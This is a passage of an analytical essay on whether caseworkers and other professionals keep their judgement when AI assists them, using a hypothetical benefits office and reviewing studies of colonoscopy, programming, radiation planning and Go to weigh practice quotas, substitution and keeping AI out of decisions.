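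A practice quota works best if the caseworker commits to a decision before seeing the system's recommendation. Wu and colleagues similarly want survey researchers to draft their own protocols and do the initial coding themselves, because an AI's version would anchor their judgement. The quota should also include hard claims. Choosing claims at random would include some, whereas a manager under pressure would be tempted to assign the quickest ones.

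*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends testing unaided performance on cases that staff have not seen before and whose correct answers independent judges have already settled. Examiners should count false alarms as well as misses, since a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. Examiners can plant errors when natural ones are rare, but planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake someone thought to include.

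Both kinds of test need a fair number of cases. If caseworkers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 72% and 88%. The office could therefore detect a fall from 80% to 60%, but it would need several rounds to detect a decline of 2 or 3 points. With only one or two planted errors per caseworker, the test would measure the office's overall rate but provide very little information about any individual.

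Trainees have to decide real cases. If six of the 60 caseworkers retire each year, the office needs about six recruits a year who learn to decide claims before they rely on the software. Hiring six people to chase documents would keep the headcount up without replacing any of the lost skill.

American laboratories already limit staff who screen cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours. Under the rule, as quoted by ASCT (2012), a professional society for these screeners, this is an absolute maximum and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. Supervisors set each person's own limit based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months. In the benefits office, a cap of 30 claims a day would also prevent a manager from leaving the job to six caseworkers, because the roughly 455 claims arriving each working day would require at least 16.

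A cap will not help for long if the volume of work grows faster than the staff. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats the burden on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the work each one takes, and argues that strengthening review only postpones failure where anyone can keep submitting more material. It contrasts this with diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls the caseload and better review may keep pace. The benefits office falls between the two, because the number of eligible people limits its claims but claimants could use AI to file far more appeals.

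Reviewers must be able to overrule the system in practice as well as under the rules. Howarth (2026) calls this "intervention reality" in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, meaning that a reviewer can pause, override or escalate a case without being punished for slowing the work. The benefits office could ask caseworkers for a one-sentence explanation whether they agree or disagree with the system, so that agreeing is no longer the easier choice. It could also ask them what stops them from disagreeing. One of the eight experts interviewed for Huseynova's *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace* recommends consulting workers before the rollout, though another warns that this takes a long time.

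Outage drills show whether staff have enough skill left to last until help arrives. Gan and Gan point out that training begun after a failure can't protect decisions made before the training takes effect. Suppose the office needs 20 competent caseworkers throughout an outage, loses 10% of them each quarter, and takes a year to train replacements. It must start with 28 to still have 20 in the fourth quarter, because 20 ÷ 0.9³ is 27.4. It could manage with fewer if some claims can safely wait, so the drill should also identify those claims.

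### What a practice quota costs

Suppose, using simpler figures than in the earlier example, that the office decides 100,000 claims a year, and that each takes 15 minutes with the system and 30 without it. Using the system for every claim saves 25,000 hours a year. A 20% quota means deciding 20,000 claims unaided, which adds 5,000 hours, or about 3.3 posts at 1,500 working hours per post.

The quota reduces the time saved by a fifth, however long aided and unaided claims take, because the office gives up the saving on exactly a fifth of its claims. But the number of posts needed to meet the quota grows as the software gets faster. If an aided claim took 5 minutes, the same quota would add about 8,300 hours of work, or 5.6 posts, and cutting it would look more attractive to anyone trying to save money.

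Practicing without the system takes staff time and also leads to more errors. In the office's first month, caseworkers got 99% of claims right with the system and 92% without it. At those rates, 20,000 unaided decisions would include 1,400 more wrong ones than the same number of aided decisions. Claimants should not suffer for the caseworkers' practice, so the office could reveal the system's recommendation after the caseworker has decided, and review any claim where the two disagree. This would add some time, but it would catch many of the extra errors and show caseworkers where they went wrong.

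Nor is 20% necessarily enough. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models skill as something people gain by working on cases themselves and lose on the cases they leave to AI. The smallest share they must work on to keep their skill constant is

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how quickly people learn and *γ* is how quickly unused skill fades. If a 20% quota is just sufficient when the system is wrong on 5% of claims, the formula requires 56% once the error rate falls to 1%. The quota would then use up more than half of the time saved. For radiology, where the AI is already good, the paper arrives at more than nine cases in ten.

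These figures depend on the assumption that people learn less from their cases as the AI fails less often. That is plausible for someone working alongside the system, who mostly watches it succeed. It is less plausible for a caseworker who decides a claim alone and then finds out whether she was right, since she can learn from the claim even if the system would also have got it right. The office can check by testing caseworkers' unaided performance, and can raise the quota if scores fall.

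### When the budget pressure reaches the maintenance work

The main objection is that the pressures that cause drift also act on the work meant to prevent it. A manager who needs 3.3 posts to clear a backlog can take them from the practice quota, and the caseworkers will seem no worse at first. Drills and training are just as easy to postpone. If an institution can't keep its caseworkers from drifting, there is little reason to expect it to be better at maintaining a programme to prevent drift.

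Supporters of maintenance reply that an outside body can take the choice away from the manager. Gan and Gan cite American nuclear power stations as an example. To keep active status, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every licensed operator also takes an annual operating test. A plant manager can't waive any of these rules to save money. Gan and Gan suggest the same three requirements for checking AI: a minimum amount of unaided work, a periodic test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum.

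They also estimate what a binding standard might cost. In their simulation, an organisation bears all the harm from missed errors and chooses how much human skill to maintain. The rule requires its staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the automated checker fails. With the two weaker checkers, the rule adds no cost because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to costs, but the total is still about a third lower than with the middling checker. These figures come from chosen parameters rather than a real workplace.

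Outside bodies can require practice, as this reply shows, but that doesn't establish that the requirement preserves the skill. An operator can complete the shifts without facing anything difficult, which is why the annual test matters. Gan and Gan say that researchers have yet to measure the long-run effects of requiring people to keep skills in reserve. They propose giving an automated checker to teams in random order, randomly assigning extra training, and then testing everyone without the checker.

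The outside body also has to keep up its own effort. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots practise manual flying, and a government auditor later found that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often they did. Limits can also loosen as technology changes. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, when machines began to guide the screening of cervical smears, regulators agreed to count a slide as half if the screener cleared it after looking at the areas the machine had picked out. A screener can therefore clear 200 such slides under a limit of 100. This may be reasonable, because such a review involves less work, but the official limit stayed at 100 while the amount of human checking behind it changed.

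Maintenance also can't stop an institution that openly decides to replace people. According to one of Huseynova's interviewees, JP Morgan Chase introduced an AI tool to help managers assess job candidates. Managers spent a year working with it to reduce its biases, and then the bank automated the assessments and laid off some of the managers. If this second-hand account is right, the managers' skill had not faded, so more practice would not have saved their role. Only a rule requiring human decisions could have done that.

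A practice quota may be hardest to enforce in the offices that need it most. A reactor operator who has lost the necessary skill may cause an accident that the whole country hears about. When a benefits office loses its skill, the wrong refusals are scattered among thousands of households, and few people outside them notice. The ministry that would have to enforce the quota may also be the one asking the office to save money.

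## Two other positions: accept substitution, or keep AI out of the decision

People in the dispute so far have assumed that institutions should try to keep human judgement real, and have disagreed about whether they can. But if the software decides claims better than caseworkers do, perhaps the benefits office should let it. Or perhaps the office should never have allowed software to propose decisions.

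### The case for letting the system decide

The case for accepting substitution is that a claimant needs the right decision quickly, and a caseworker who makes the decision worse doesn't help her. On this view, drift is no loss wherever the system does better alone, and it is wasteful to pay people to slow the system down and overrule it when it is right. In a hospital, patients can die when a doctor talks herself out of a correct diagnosis from the AI. Someone who takes this view could still object when an office that has drifted pretends that its caseworkers decide, but would change the rules rather than retrain the caseworkers.

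The best evidence for this position comes from a 2024 paper by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who do not hold it themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did it together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

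The table compares the combination of person and AI with the better of the two alone. The review expresses each gap as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower. People with AI also beat unaided people by a *g* of 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues call this "human augmentation", but it does not measure whether those people could still do the work without the AI.

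| Experiments | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, much as a caseworker awards or refuses a claim. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work, such as text or images. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and may be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably not chance.

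Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more to their combined performance than the kind of task did. In one experimental set-up from the review, participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, sometimes with a note about how accurate the AI was on similar cases. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%, so giving people the final decision lowered accuracy by four percentage points compared with the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people using the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

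Newer AI has not overturned the result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract the results of 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The shortfall looks larger than before, but the confidence intervals overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

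Vaccaro and colleagues say in the 2024 review that they do not think combining people and AI is a bad idea. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the result is mostly evidence against that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but there were only four comparisons. The 2026 analysis, which had more data, also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but it cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

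The benefits office uses the arrangement that does badly. The office might do better if the software worked out an applicant's income from her payslips and a caseworker judged whether she had a good reason for leaving her last job.

The strength of the case for substitution in the benefits office depends heavily on how good the software is. The next table uses the earlier rates at which caseworkers make mistakes, catch the system's errors and wrongly overturn its correct decisions.

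| Who decides 100,000 claims | Wrong decisions a year if the system errs on 5% | Wrong decisions a year if the system errs on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Practised caseworkers without AI | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| The system alone | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Practised caseworkers reviewing the system | 1,950 | 1,190 |
| Drifted caseworkers reviewing the system | 5,450 | 1,890 |

Over the long run, human review would beat the weaker system even if the reviewers' skills were up to date only one year in seven, but it would lose to the better system even if their skills were always up to date. The figures for practised reviewers may also be too generous, because in experiments where the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding a person made the results worse on average.

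An advocate of substitution can also point to the time that review takes. Practised reviewers of the weaker system, at an hour per claim, spend 100,000 hours a year to prevent 3,050 mistakes, or about 33 hours for each. The office might help more people if its caseworkers spent that time finding eligible families who had never applied.

### What average accuracy leaves out

An average can hide a rare failure, and the test that produced the average can miss it entirely. Some of the studies in the 2024 review estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images, and others from as many as 500. A test of 500 cases has a 61% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 1,000. In the benefits office, that fault would affect about 100 claimants a year, and they might all be people who had changed their names after a divorce.

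Accuracy figures also don't show who answers for a wrong refusal or whether the claimant can contest it. An office could let software decide and give every claimant a right of appeal to a person. That would preserve some accountability, but only if the appeals staff can still judge a claim for themselves. It wouldn't help people who don't appeal, perhaps because they assume the computer must be right.

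An accuracy score describes one version of the software on one set of cases, so it may no longer hold after a software update or a new housing law. To detect this, the office could have experienced caseworkers decide 2,000 random claims a year without seeing the system's answers. This would take at least 2,000 hours, or a fiftieth of the effort of reviewing every claim, plus time to settle disagreements, since caseworkers make mistakes too.

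If the system's true error rate is 5%, a year's sample will usually put it between 4% and 6%, but a month's sample of about 167 claims could put it anywhere from roughly 2% to 8%. An update that raised the error rate to 7% could therefore go unnoticed for several months, adding about 170 wrong decisions each month.

Someone who accepts substitution can reasonably say that this is still far cheaper than keeping 60 caseworkers. But 2,000 hours is little more than one full-time post, so if the system were failing, someone in the office could tell, but there would be almost nobody to take over its work.

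### The case for keeping AI out

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. Their objection is to how the systems work when people use them as intended, so making fewer errors would not answer it.

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a whole field, such as law or medicine, rather than a particular court or hospital. People inside the field learn those norms from one another, argue about them and slowly change them. People outside accept the field's decisions partly because they trust that process. In an early draft of the essay, Hartzog and Silbey describe three ways AI damages the process.

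The first is the loss of expertise, and they argue that AI harms the institution whether it is right or wrong. When the AI is right, staff become less skilled and less valued, and fewer of them pass their knowledge on to successors. When it is wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistake, or it spreads. They add that AI can only draw on the past, and cite Narayanan and Kapoor's view that predictive AI makes good predictions only "if nothing else changes". This objection applies more to a risk score fitted to old cases than to a general-purpose model that can read a regulation issued this morning.

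AI also cuts deliberation short. Suppose an insurer's software chooses which medical bills to pay. When it rejects a bill, the patient learns that she owes more but not whether there was a good reason, and the staff who might have questioned the rule never see it applied. The system's developers have in effect made a moral choice that belonged to the insurer.

Hartzog and Silbey use Stanislav Petrov as an example of what is lost when AI replaces human decision-makers. Petrov, a Soviet officer, disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error. An advocate of substitution could reply that people also ignore correct warnings, and that one success doesn't show which happens more often. But average accuracy is a poor guide when a single error could start a nuclear war.

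Finally, AI isolates people. Colleagues who might have disagreed and still learned to work together each consult a machine instead. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Among recipients, 54% saw the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy.

Hartzog and Silbey's strongest example of an institution failing despite good outputs is a tax demand. The government says its new AI system has found that you owe $100,000 in unpaid taxes. Nobody can say exactly how the system reached the figure, but officials assume it is free of bias and calculation errors. Even if the figure is correct, the government has given you no reasons that you could dispute, and you can't tell whether your neighbour would get the same treatment. Hartzog and Silbey call this an arbitrary use of power. Their argument is weaker if a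 system can give reasons for an official to check and defend, but someone must still be able to check them.

The essay also responds directly to those who believe in maintenance. It quotes two scholars who would allow AI into a bureaucracy if people remain clearly accountable, can verify that the system works, and do not let it undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that profit and the wish to get the job done quickly gradually weaken such safeguards, and that resisting the temptation indefinitely would take "superhuman willpower". They therefore share much of the pessimism of those who think augmentation only delays substitution, but they think society can still refuse.

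The essay calls for narrower bans than its argument suggests. It proposes outright bans on certain practices, such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, and dismisses ethics principles, individual consent and risk-management guardrails as insufficient. A ban on AI in benefit decisions would fit its argument, but the essay does not propose one.

The AI researcher Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the essay but wants the word "generative" in its title, because he thinks its argument is about current approaches to AI. The narrower title would leave out some of the tools closest to the benefits office. Hartzog and Silbey explicitly include predictive systems and discuss the algorithms courts use for bail and sentencing.

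The essay's weakness is its evidence. Examples such as a US Food and Drug Administration tool that reportedly invents studies show that officials have used AI badly. But Hartzog and Silbey don't compare institutions that adopted AI with similar ones that refused it, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage was inevitable.

### The cost of refusing help

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract of his response, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to measure it against institutions as they ought to function. Real courts and universities often fall short of that ideal, and AI might correct some of their failings. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time".

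The comparison matters most to people who now get no help. According to Paul Horwitz's review of both papers in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Perlman distinguishes comparing imperfect AI assistance with a competent lawyer from comparing it with no assistance. For a tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer, the second comparison is the realistic one. In the benefits office, keeping AI out would mean 8,000 wrong decisions a year, 3,000 more than even the weaker system would make alone. The people affected by those extra mistakes might not care much about the office's institutional health.

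However, lifting a ban does not guarantee that people get help. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI won't automatically deliver legal outcomes at lower cost, and it lists regulation, human oversight and the adversarial nature of legal disputes as obstacles. For example, a tenant gains less from an AI adviser if her landlord has one too.

Horwitz thinks the dispute reflects two ways of making decisions about AI. Perlman wants to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. Horwitz thinks Hartzog and Silbey's position makes more sense as a precautionary argument that the possible harm is too severe and too hard to reverse for society to wait for proof. He finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point because it largely leaves out the shared norms that Hartzog and Silbey want to protect. But he also notes that commitment to institutions was declining before AI,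 and he compares AI to an accelerant poured on a burning house.

An institution can partly test whether the harm is reversible, for instance with outage drills. The better the benefits office copes with the software switched off, the less reason it has for precaution.

### Where the four positions disagree

Some of the disagreement is about values. No experiment can determine how many extra wrong decisions a society should accept in order to have a person who decides each claim and can explain the decision. But the four positions also depend on different answers to five factual questions.

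| Question | Augmentation only delays substitution | Augmentation lasts with maintenance | Accept substitution | Keep AI out of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do assisted people lose the skills they need? | Yes, sooner or later | Not if they keep practising | Perhaps, but it matters little where the system is better alone | Yes, and they stop passing knowledge on |
| Do incentives push managers to shrink the human role? | Yes, and competition punishes those who resist | Yes, but outside rules can restrain them | Yes, and managers are often right to do it | Yes, and the same incentives weaken safeguards |
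| Does human input keep its value as AI improves? | It shrinks towards nothing | Yes, if people stay skilled | Not where people lower accuracy | Yes, because people supply reasons, dissent and legitimacy |
| Can institutions sustain the effort for decades? | No | Yes, with protected funding and enforcement | Perhaps, but the money could do more good elsewhere | No, so it is safer to refuse at the start |
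| Can an institution withdraw the system and carry on? | Less easily each year | Yes, if it rehearses | It needs a fallback, but not a full staff | Probably not, once its expertise has gone |

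## Do assisted people lose the skills they need?

Some assisted people do lose skills, but there is better evidence that AI keeps people from learning new ones. A caseworker who makes a wrong decision while using AI may have lost the skill she needed, or she may never have learned it. She may also have the skill but fail to use it, because she has stopped paying close attention or trusts the AI too much. These four problems call for different remedies.

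### Colonoscopies in Poland

The main evidence that experienced people get worse comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived and in the three months after.

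Before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But they found as many advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) per examination as before. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

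Budzyń and colleagues compared results from before and after AI arrived, but without a comparison group of centres that had no AI, they can't tell whether AI caused the difference. Other things changed too. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

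The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients were examined. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Chance could also have contributed, since detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates, and some of those rates may have been unusually high by luck.

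In the second period, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That is lower than their unaided rate before the system arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. Both rates in the second period would have been lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had become less skilled or less careful. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors changed, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their doctors may have done worse than usual when they worked without it.

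Budzyń and Romańczyk said the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", The Hospitalist reported, though their co-author Yuichi Mori says in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that more studies are needed to confirm it.

If the AI did cause the fall, it's more likely that the doctors looked less carefully than that they forgot what an adenoma looks like. Three months seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. Longer use may lead people to forget skills. Scientific American describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, once it was gone, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

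The Polish result casts doubt on practice quotas. In the second period the doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI, more than twice the 20% quota suggested for the benefits office. If AI caused the fall, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Perhaps the doctors needed feedback as well as practice, since a doctor who misses an adenoma rarely finds out at the time.

### Learning to program with an assistant

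In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned half of them to have an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked, which gave the study a proper comparison group. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz on it without AI.

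The programmers with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

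Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, whereas the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

Results within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants by how they used the assistant.

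| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
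| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn, but it doesn't prove it, because the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach. Someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have learned a lot under any conditions.

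The experiment took about an hour, and nobody retested the participants later. They earned a flat fee and were asked to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. The AI group used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents that write and run code on their own. Their result is good evidence that people can complete a task without learning the skill behind it. It doesn't show whether AI erodes a skill someone already has, or whether the AI group would still have been behind after a month of working with Trio.

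In the benefits office, this is mainly a risk for recruits. A trainee who closes 20 claims a day with the software may seem to be learning the job quickly, but her manager would have to test her without it to know whether she is.

### "Intuition rust" among cancer specialists

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed people who were already experts, and for longer. They spent a year at a five-site North American hospital system where an AI tool had begun to draft radiation treatment plans. The 42 participants were mostly oncologists, medical physicists and dosimetrists, who work out how to aim the radiation. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people talked through their work as they did it.

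With the AI, planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly, which pleased managers. But one dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting" because he found it harder to sense when something was wrong with a complex plan. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgement "intuition rust". By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

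These are mostly self-reports. The researchers did ask a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to, but the exercise was informal and had no measured baseline or comparison group. A specialist who has started to worry about AI might also notice ordinary lapses she would once have ignored.

The study also contains some evidence against a loss of skills. Senior staff often ignored the AI on unusual cases. Partway through the year, the researchers added a log to the tool that showed which colleagues had changed a plan and why. Participants said the log made them less inclined to accept the AI's suggestions blindly. One oncologist reported that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed, which they could not have done if they had lost most of their skills.

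Some participants had found their own ways to maintain their skills. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist ran a weekly contest in which colleagues guessed the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Nobody tested whether these habits preserved their skills, and most of their colleagues did nothing similar.

### How Go players got better

Go experts improved after AI overtook them. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and programs of similar strength soon followed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used another program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move affected the player's chance of winning compared with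 the best move available.

The quality of professional play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also departed earlier in the game from known sequences of moves, and the quality of these novel moves rose nearly twice as much as that of other moves.

The players might have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence, so players had no memorised sequence to follow. Players' responses to moves that the AI would not have chosen also improved.

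This is also a before-and-after comparison, with no control group of professionals who never studied with AI. The case for a causal effect is still stronger than in the Polish study, because a record that had been flat for 66 years is unlikely to have turned upwards just then for some other reason. However, the study used KataGo to rate the players, so they were measured by the standards of the kind of program they had been studying.

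Professional Go players study with AI but then have to play without it, which is the crucial difference from the benefits office. They decide on a move, and afterwards the program can show them what they missed. An earlier paper on Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that players seem to improve when they can observe the AI's reasoning. The nearest equivalent at the benefits office is a practice quota in which caseworkers see the software's analysis only after they have decided.

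### Other trials, with mixed results

Several experiments outside games also suggest that the form of help matters. In one reviewed in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Song Yao, 2026), high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% better marks in practice but 17% worse marks in an exam without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam marks did not suffer. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a guided AI system gained about half a standard deviation more than those who used a plain assistant. But the system's developers ran that study, and the figure covers only what people had learned immediately afterwards.

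Results from workplaces are more mixed. Song Yao describes a three-month trial in which practising patent lawyers drafted better documents with AI. When they later did a task without it, the senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had never had it. The junior lawyers did no better on average than their control group, but more of them did very well and more did badly. An average effect of zero can therefore include some people who learned faster and others who hardly learned at all. In a call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it, so they had evidently learned something from it.

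Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study relied on traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT came out, ratings rose slightly less for users with stronger traces, by about 6% of the average gain. There was no clear relationship among users who had also reached contests that ban AI. Yao attributes this to the contests selecting people who use AI to practise more and excluding those who use it to avoid practising. But a user might leave the same traces by choosing easier problems, and the timing of the shift towards them doesn't closely match the release of any AI tool.

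### Telling the four effects apart

The office can separate the effects by combining the two tests described earlier. Suppose a caseworker knows she is being tested without the software and does her best. If she fails a test she used to pass, she has lost skill. If she has never been able to pass, she never acquired the skill.

If she passes but misses planted errors in her everyday work, the problem is her attention or her trust in the system. The office's software can show which documents she opened. If she never looked at the payslip, she wasn't paying attention. If she read it, saw that the figures didn't match and still approved the recommendation, she probably trusted the system too much, although she may also have been afraid to overrule it.

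| Effect | Can practice reverse it? | What the studies above measured |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Probably, if people also learn which of their decisions were wrong | Some of Ehsan and colleagues' participants practised every week, but nobody tested the results |
| Never acquiring a skill | Only with teaching, because there is no old skill to refresh | Shen and Tamkin gave one quiz and did not retrain anyone |
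| Paying less attention | Unclear, since doctors in Poland did worse although they did nearly half their examinations unaided | Budzyń and colleagues did not follow the doctors after the AI was withdrawn or after any retraining |
| Trusting the system too much | Practice at the task may not be enough, because people also need to see the system fail | Ehsan and colleagues' participants said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI helped |

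Trust may be the hardest of these for a practice quota to fix. Yao cites a study in which experienced radiologists and novices alike made more wrong diagnoses with wrong advice from an AI than with no advice. If years of practice didn't protect the radiologists, handling a few claims a week without the software may not protect a caseworker. She might benefit more from regularly reviewing claims the software got wrong.

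None of these studies measured how quickly people recover, and Ehsan and colleagues leave that question to future research, so the following estimates are guesses. Attention might return within a day if people knew that a colleague would check their work. An experienced caseworker might need weeks to refresh a faded skill, and a recruit who never learned the job might need as long as an ordinary trainee. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Aviation has dealt with the problem for longer, but a pilot's manual flying may fade at a different rate from a caseworker's judgement.

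### A trial that could settle the matter

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would spend one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This design would work well for measuring changes in attention, which may happen quickly. It would work less well for measuring lasting skill loss, because a doctor who lost skill while using AI in the first period would carry that loss into the second, and the trial would underestimate AI's effect.

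A better way to study lasting effects is to assign people to different amounts of practice and keep them there for years. A benefits agency with several offices could do this when it first installs the software, by assigning caseworkers at random to four groups:

1. They decide every claim without AI.
2. They use AI on every claim.
3. They use AI but decide 20% of claims alone, and then learn whether independent judges agree with them.
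4. They use AI and decide 20% of claims alone, but get no feedback.

Every caseworker would take a test without AI before the software arrives and every six months for five years. Recruits and experienced caseworkers would need separate analyses, since recruits have little skill to lose. After three years, the agency could give half of the second group a practice quota with feedback and measure how much skill they recover and how long it takes.

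A few hundred caseworkers could be enough for the trial. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. The usual formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)², or about 63 caseworkers per group. If 10% of them leave each year, only 59% will remain after five years, so each group should start with about 107, for a total of 428 across the four groups. The agency would need more people in the second group to study recovery, and more in every group to get firm results for recruits alone.

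It would be harder to stop people from using AI when they are assigned to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. The agency would have to hide the recommendation on practice claims and watch for caseworkers who paste the file into their own chatbot.

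If the caseworkers who used AI on every claim fell behind those who never used it, while those with a quota and feedback kept up, that would be the most direct evidence that skills can be maintained. If the quota groups fell just as far behind, the agency would need a larger quota or a different remedy, and the pessimists would have a stronger case. The fourth group would show whether practice works without feedback, which the Polish study gives some reason to doubt. If no group fell behind, caseworkers would have kept their skills through five years of AI without special effort, and the office could spend the money for its practice quota on something else.

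## Would managers who foresee the loss still choose it?

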